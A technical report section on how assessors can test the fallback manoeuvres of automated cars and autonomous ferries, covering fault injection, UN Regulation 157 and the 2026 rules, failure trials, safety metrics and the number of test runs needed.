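A driver on board also needs support when returning to traffic. Karakaya's participants mostly pulled out into the middle lane at low speed. Karakaya recommends that the car at least correct the steering briefly when a dangerous situation develops. The car could also advise the driver to build up speed on the shoulder before joining traffic.

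## Testing whether the fallback works

A car or ship seldom uses its fallback, so a fault in it can stay hidden for years. An assessor therefore needs evidence that the fallback works before anyone depends on it.

### What evidence to ask for

An assessor can ask for six kinds of evidence, in an order where each builds on the ones before it.

1. A list of triggers. It should cover faults, the edges of the ODD, lost radio links and the behaviour of the people on board, and explain how the designers looked for triggers they had missed. A list of component failures would not have covered the Cruise collision, in which every part worked as designed.
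2. The fallback for each trigger, with the equipment it needs. If the trigger disables any of that equipment, the design fails on paper. One example is a shoulder stop as the response to a dead rear sensor.
3. Fault injection, in which engineers deliberately cause each fault in a running system. A sensor can go silent, freeze at its last value or give a wrong value that looks plausible. Each fault should also occur at awkward moments, such as halfway through a lane change.
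4. Tests with a human who never responds. These should run to the end, including the wait. A ferry that holds its position for two minutes has not shown that it can do so for an hour.
5. Tests with a human who responds badly, for example by grabbing the wheel and letting go, or by steering towards an occupied lane.
6. Monitoring in service, to find what the other five missed.

A trained driver can act out bad responses from a script, but the script contains only mistakes that somebody has thought of, so testers also need ordinary people who don't know what is coming. In a hypothetical test with 30 participants, a mistake that one driver in 20 makes has a 79% chance of appearing at least once, but a mistake that one in 100 makes has a 26% chance.

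### Approval tests under Regulation 157

Regulation 157 combines an audit of the manufacturer's documents with track and road tests. Under the text the United Nations published in March 2023, the approval authority chooses the speeds, targets and bends for the track tests. It may induce faults or artificially bring the car to the edge of its ODD.

The manufacturer first has to demonstrate that the car meets the rules for takeover requests and minimal risk manoeuvres. The authority then verifies these points during the track and road tests:

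| Part of the sequence | What the authority verifies |
|---|---|
| Takeover request | The car issues one for planned and unplanned events, after failures and certain collisions, and when the driver is absent or unbuckled; the warning escalates |
| Start of the manoeuvre | It follows an unanswered request |
| During the manoeuvre | Only a driver takeover or standstill ends it; a car that can change lanes does so when a change is possible |
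| At standstill | The hazard lights are on, and the driver cannot simply reactivate the system |
| Driver input | The driver can override the system, but an unintentional action does not switch it off |

The fault check is the weakest part of this programme. The authority has to simulate a fault in at least one unit of the system, and it does not test several simultaneous failures. Suppose a system has 40 units, and the car responds badly to a fault in two of them. Checking one unit at random has a 5% chance of finding the problem, and checking ten at random has a 44% chance. An authority that uses the audit to pick the most suspicious unit will do better, but an assessor should still ask the manufacturer for results from all 40. The manufacturer should also test a second fault during the fallback, since a first fault has usually just triggered the fallback.

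The road tests take place in ordinary traffic, but only after the car has passed the track tests and the authority has assessed the risk. The car must be free of faults, so the tests don't show how real traffic reacts to a car that is stopping with a failed sensor.

Simulation may cover cases that are hard to stage, but it cannot replace the physical tests. The manufacturer has to show that the simulation is valid for the scenario, and the authority may compare its results with those from track tests.

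The UK government's *Assessment of ALKS against the Monitoring & Control Tests* (2021) examines what evidence the original 60 km/h rules would produce. It cites physical tests for avoiding collisions ahead, but for the takeover request and the stop that follows, it cites an audit, a physical check of the driver interface and a demonstration drive. It acknowledges that a car stopping in its lane is a risk to vehicles behind, and proposes reducing the risk by requiring drivers to respond, which would not help if the driver has fallen ill.

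### Audit, simulation, track and road under the 2026 rules

The 2026 UN rules rely more on evidence from the manufacturer. UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers need audited safety management for the whole life of the system, and that their test environments, including virtual ones, must meet strict credibility criteria. A June proposal for the Global Technical Regulation, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. Its detailed track provisions apply when "confirmatory" track tests are conducted or required, so the assessor apparently will not run such tests in every case.

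Each method can answer different questions about a fallback:

| Method | What it does well | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | Checks that every trigger has a fallback that can still work | Software that behaves differently from its documents |
| Simulation | Varies traffic, timing and faults thousands of times | Anything nobody modelled |
| Track test | Tests real brakes and sensors with injected faults | Real traffic and unprepared drivers |
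| Road test | Shows how traffic reacts and how often the system activates needlessly | Rare or dangerous failures |

The new rules may keep some figures from Regulation 157. A May proposal for the Global Technical Regulation set a deceleration of 4 m/s² for certain fallbacks, according to GlobalAutoRegs, and Regulation 157 uses the same value.

According to GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom pointed out in September 2026 that Regulation 185 contains requirements with no specific provision for assessing them, and assessment provisions with no matching requirement. An assessor should therefore draw up a table that pairs each fallback requirement with a piece of evidence, and look for empty cells.

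National tests may be stricter. China published its mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026, and it will apply to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, a Level 3 system must be able to change lanes in a minimal risk manoeuvre when the user fails to take over. A manufacturer selling in China therefore needs test runs in which the user doesn't respond and the vehicle changes lanes.

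### Failure trials for vessels

Vessels with dynamic positioning have undergone failure trials for decades. Under IMO's 2017 guidelines, designers of class 2 and class 3 vessels analyse each part that could fail and predict the effect of its failure. The crew then check these predictions by causing failures on the water while surveyors watch. The guidelines call for a full survey when the vessel enters service and at least every five years after that, with a shorter survey every year.

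To test a harbour ferry that uses station-keeping as its fallback, the crew could introduce faults while the ferry is under way and leave the alert unanswered. In separate trials, they could stop one thruster, jam another at full power, shut down a switchboard, freeze the navigation computer and disconnect the radio link. They could also make one position sensor drift by a few centimetres a second, which is harder to detect than a sudden jump. For each trial, the crew would record how far the ferry moved before it settled and compare this distance with the space available in the harbour.

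Testing in good weather can give misleading results. With illustrative figures, the example ferry from the station-keeping calculations can just hold against an 11 m/s side wind after losing half its side thrust, but holding against a 5 m/s wind uses only a fifth of the remaining thrust. A trial in calm weather can show that the software reacts correctly, but not that the ferry would hold its position at the edge of its operational envelope. The crew can imitate stronger wind by pulling the vessel sideways with a tug or a line whose tension is measured, although a steady pull does not reproduce gusts.

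Governments plan to gather evidence on autonomous cargo ships in the experience-building phase of the MASS Code. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) says that work on the mandatory Code in 2028 will draw on the results. The framework for the phase does not exist yet, so companies operating such ships now should keep their own records of what triggered each fallback, the weather, the distance moved, the time until a human had control and any effect on other vessels.

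These records will be more useful for finding the causes of failures than for proving that failures are rare. As an illustration, if 20 ships each enter a fallback state ten times a year, two years produce 400 cases. Even if none of those cases ended in failure, the true failure rate could be as high as 0.75%.

### Measures that reveal a poor fallback

An alert can end in a human takeover, a completed manoeuvre, a return to normal or a failure. Test reports should count these outcomes separately, because quick drivers can hide a fallback that rarely works. Several other measures are also needed:

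| Measure | How to record it |
|---|---|
| Completion | Share of all alerts that end in a completed manoeuvre, and share of unanswered alerts that do |
| Time to a stable condition | Time from the alert to standstill or steady station-keeping, including the slowest 1% |
| Quality of the stopping place | Share of stops in a live lane, on a shoulder or off the road; distance at which others can see the vehicle |
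| Conflicts | Hard braking or swerving forced on others, during the manoeuvre and the wait |
| Unnecessary activations | Number per 1,000 hours of operation |

Two stops that look alike on a map can differ in safety because other drivers can see one stopped vehicle from farther away than the other. As an illustration, a driver approaching at 130 km/h who takes 2.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs 199 m to stop. A car standing in a live lane 80 m beyond a bend is therefore in a bad place, even if it stopped smoothly.

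Conflicts are much more common than collisions, so they provide evidence sooner. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the European Commission tested two possible indicators on American driving data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, and time to collision scored 0.832. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen crash looks riskier than a randomly chosen piece of normal driving, so 0.5 is no better than chance. These indicators are useful for monitoring, but a stopping car mainly endangers the traffic behind it, so a manufacturer should validate similar indicators for the rear.

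Unnecessary activations put people at risk and may teach them to ignore alerts. One Regulation 157 track test checks that the car does not brake harder than 5 m/s² for something it can safely drive over, such as a manhole lid or a small branch. A track test cannot show how often false alerts occur in a year of ordinary driving.

Except for some unnecessary activations, the events these measures count all begin with an alert, so the measures can't detect cases where the system should have issued an alert but didn't. To find those cases, the assessor needs to look at collisions, near misses and times when a person took over unprompted.

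### Why completed stops are a poor score

The table compares two hypothetical cars, one that always stops in its lane and one that tries to reach the shoulder. It uses the illustrative risk units from the earlier comparison of stopping places (205 for a stop in the lane, 40 for the shoulder) and assigns 1,000 units to a failed manoeuvre.

| Result of 1,000 fallbacks (illustrative) | Always stops in lane | Tries for the shoulder |
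|---|---|---|
| Stopped on the shoulder | 0 | 960 |
| Stopped in a live lane | 998 | 30 |
| Failed | 2 | 10 |
| Completed stops | 99.8% | 99.0% |
| Average risk | 207 units | 55 units |

The first car has the better completion rate but nearly four times the risk. If approval or a bonus depended on completed stops, engineers would have a reason to remove the lane change, because it is the part most likely to fail. Scoring where the car stops and its conflicts with other traffic on the way corrects that incentive.

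The 2026 reporting rules have the same weakness. They don't require reports of stops in unsafe places or, as SAE noted in its April 2026 submission, of conflicts on the way to the mitigated risk condition. On this reading, if a car forces a lorry to brake hard and then stops just past a bend, the rules don't require a report of a fallback failure. A collision would be reportable separately, as a critical occurrence, according to another proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs.

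Later changes seem to have left the gap open. The last amendments before the June vote changed some fallback and data-recording requirements, but GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists no new duty to report unsafe stops in its summary of them. It reports that in July the drafters of the guidance removed the provisions on the chosen stopping place and postponed the question of stops whose location may have contributed to a later collision. The guidance is still a draft, so this could change.

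The July draft added one useful example of a failure, in which the vehicle does not reach a safe state in the way its safety case describes. The manufacturer's wording therefore affects what it has to report. If it commits to stopping on the shoulder wherever one is free, a stop in the lane beside an empty shoulder is a deviation, but if it commits only to "a stop", there may be nothing to report. Assessors should insist that the safety case specify where the vehicle will stop.

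The recorded data also need to cover the whole sequence. The May and June proposals for the Global Technical Regulation would require camera images from 7 seconds before an event to 7 seconds after it. If a car is hit 12 seconds after its takeover request, the required images would start 5 seconds after the request and miss the driver's first reaction. A manufacturer that wants to learn from failed fallbacks should keep images from before the alert until the person has control or the car has left its stopping place.

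### How many successful runs are enough?

If a fallback fails with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Twenty successful track runs therefore show only that the failure rate is below about 14%. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs, and more if any of them fail:

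| Failures observed | Runs needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | about 4,700 |
| 2 | about 6,300 |

At five minutes each, 3,000 track runs take 250 hours. This is practical for one scenario but not for every combination of fault, speed and road.

Whether a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is good enough depends on how often the fallback has to work alone. In the earlier example of a fleet with 1,000 takeover requests a day, 22 drivers a day had not responded after 10 seconds. At that rate, the fallback would fail about eight times a year. A driverless fleet with 1,000 fallbacks a day would have about one failure a day.

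The manufacturer should fix the number of runs in advance. A fallback that fails on average once in 1,000 runs still has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure. If the manufacturer attempts the 3,000-run test up to ten times, changing something irrelevant after each failure, the chance of passing at least once rises to 40%.

Simulation makes 3,000 runs cheap, but they are rarely independent. Engineers often start from a few dozen scenarios and vary the speeds and distances slightly, so a fallback that copes with one version will probably cope with its neighbours. A rough correction is

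effective runs = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r),

where m is the number of variations per scenario and r is the correlation between their results. With 50 scenarios, 60 variations of each and a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 runs are worth about 98. The upper bound is then about 3% instead of 0.1% (illustrative).

More runs do not help if the simulator leaves something out. Suppose it represents 98% of the situations that cause real alerts, and the fallback might fail in all of the others. Even if 3,000 independent runs succeed, the overall failure rate could be

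0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 1 = 2.1%.

The missing 2% may include dirty sensors, a driver behind who behaves oddly, or a person under the car. Formal proofs have a similar limit because they cover only situations that meet their assumptions.

Simulation is more useful for finding failures than for certifying how often the fallback fails. Engineers can use it to run difficult cases, then repeat the worst ones on a track. They should also repeat some ordinary cases there to check that the simulated stopping distances and sensor errors match the real ones. After a software update that affects the fallback, the manufacturer has to show which of the earlier runs still apply.
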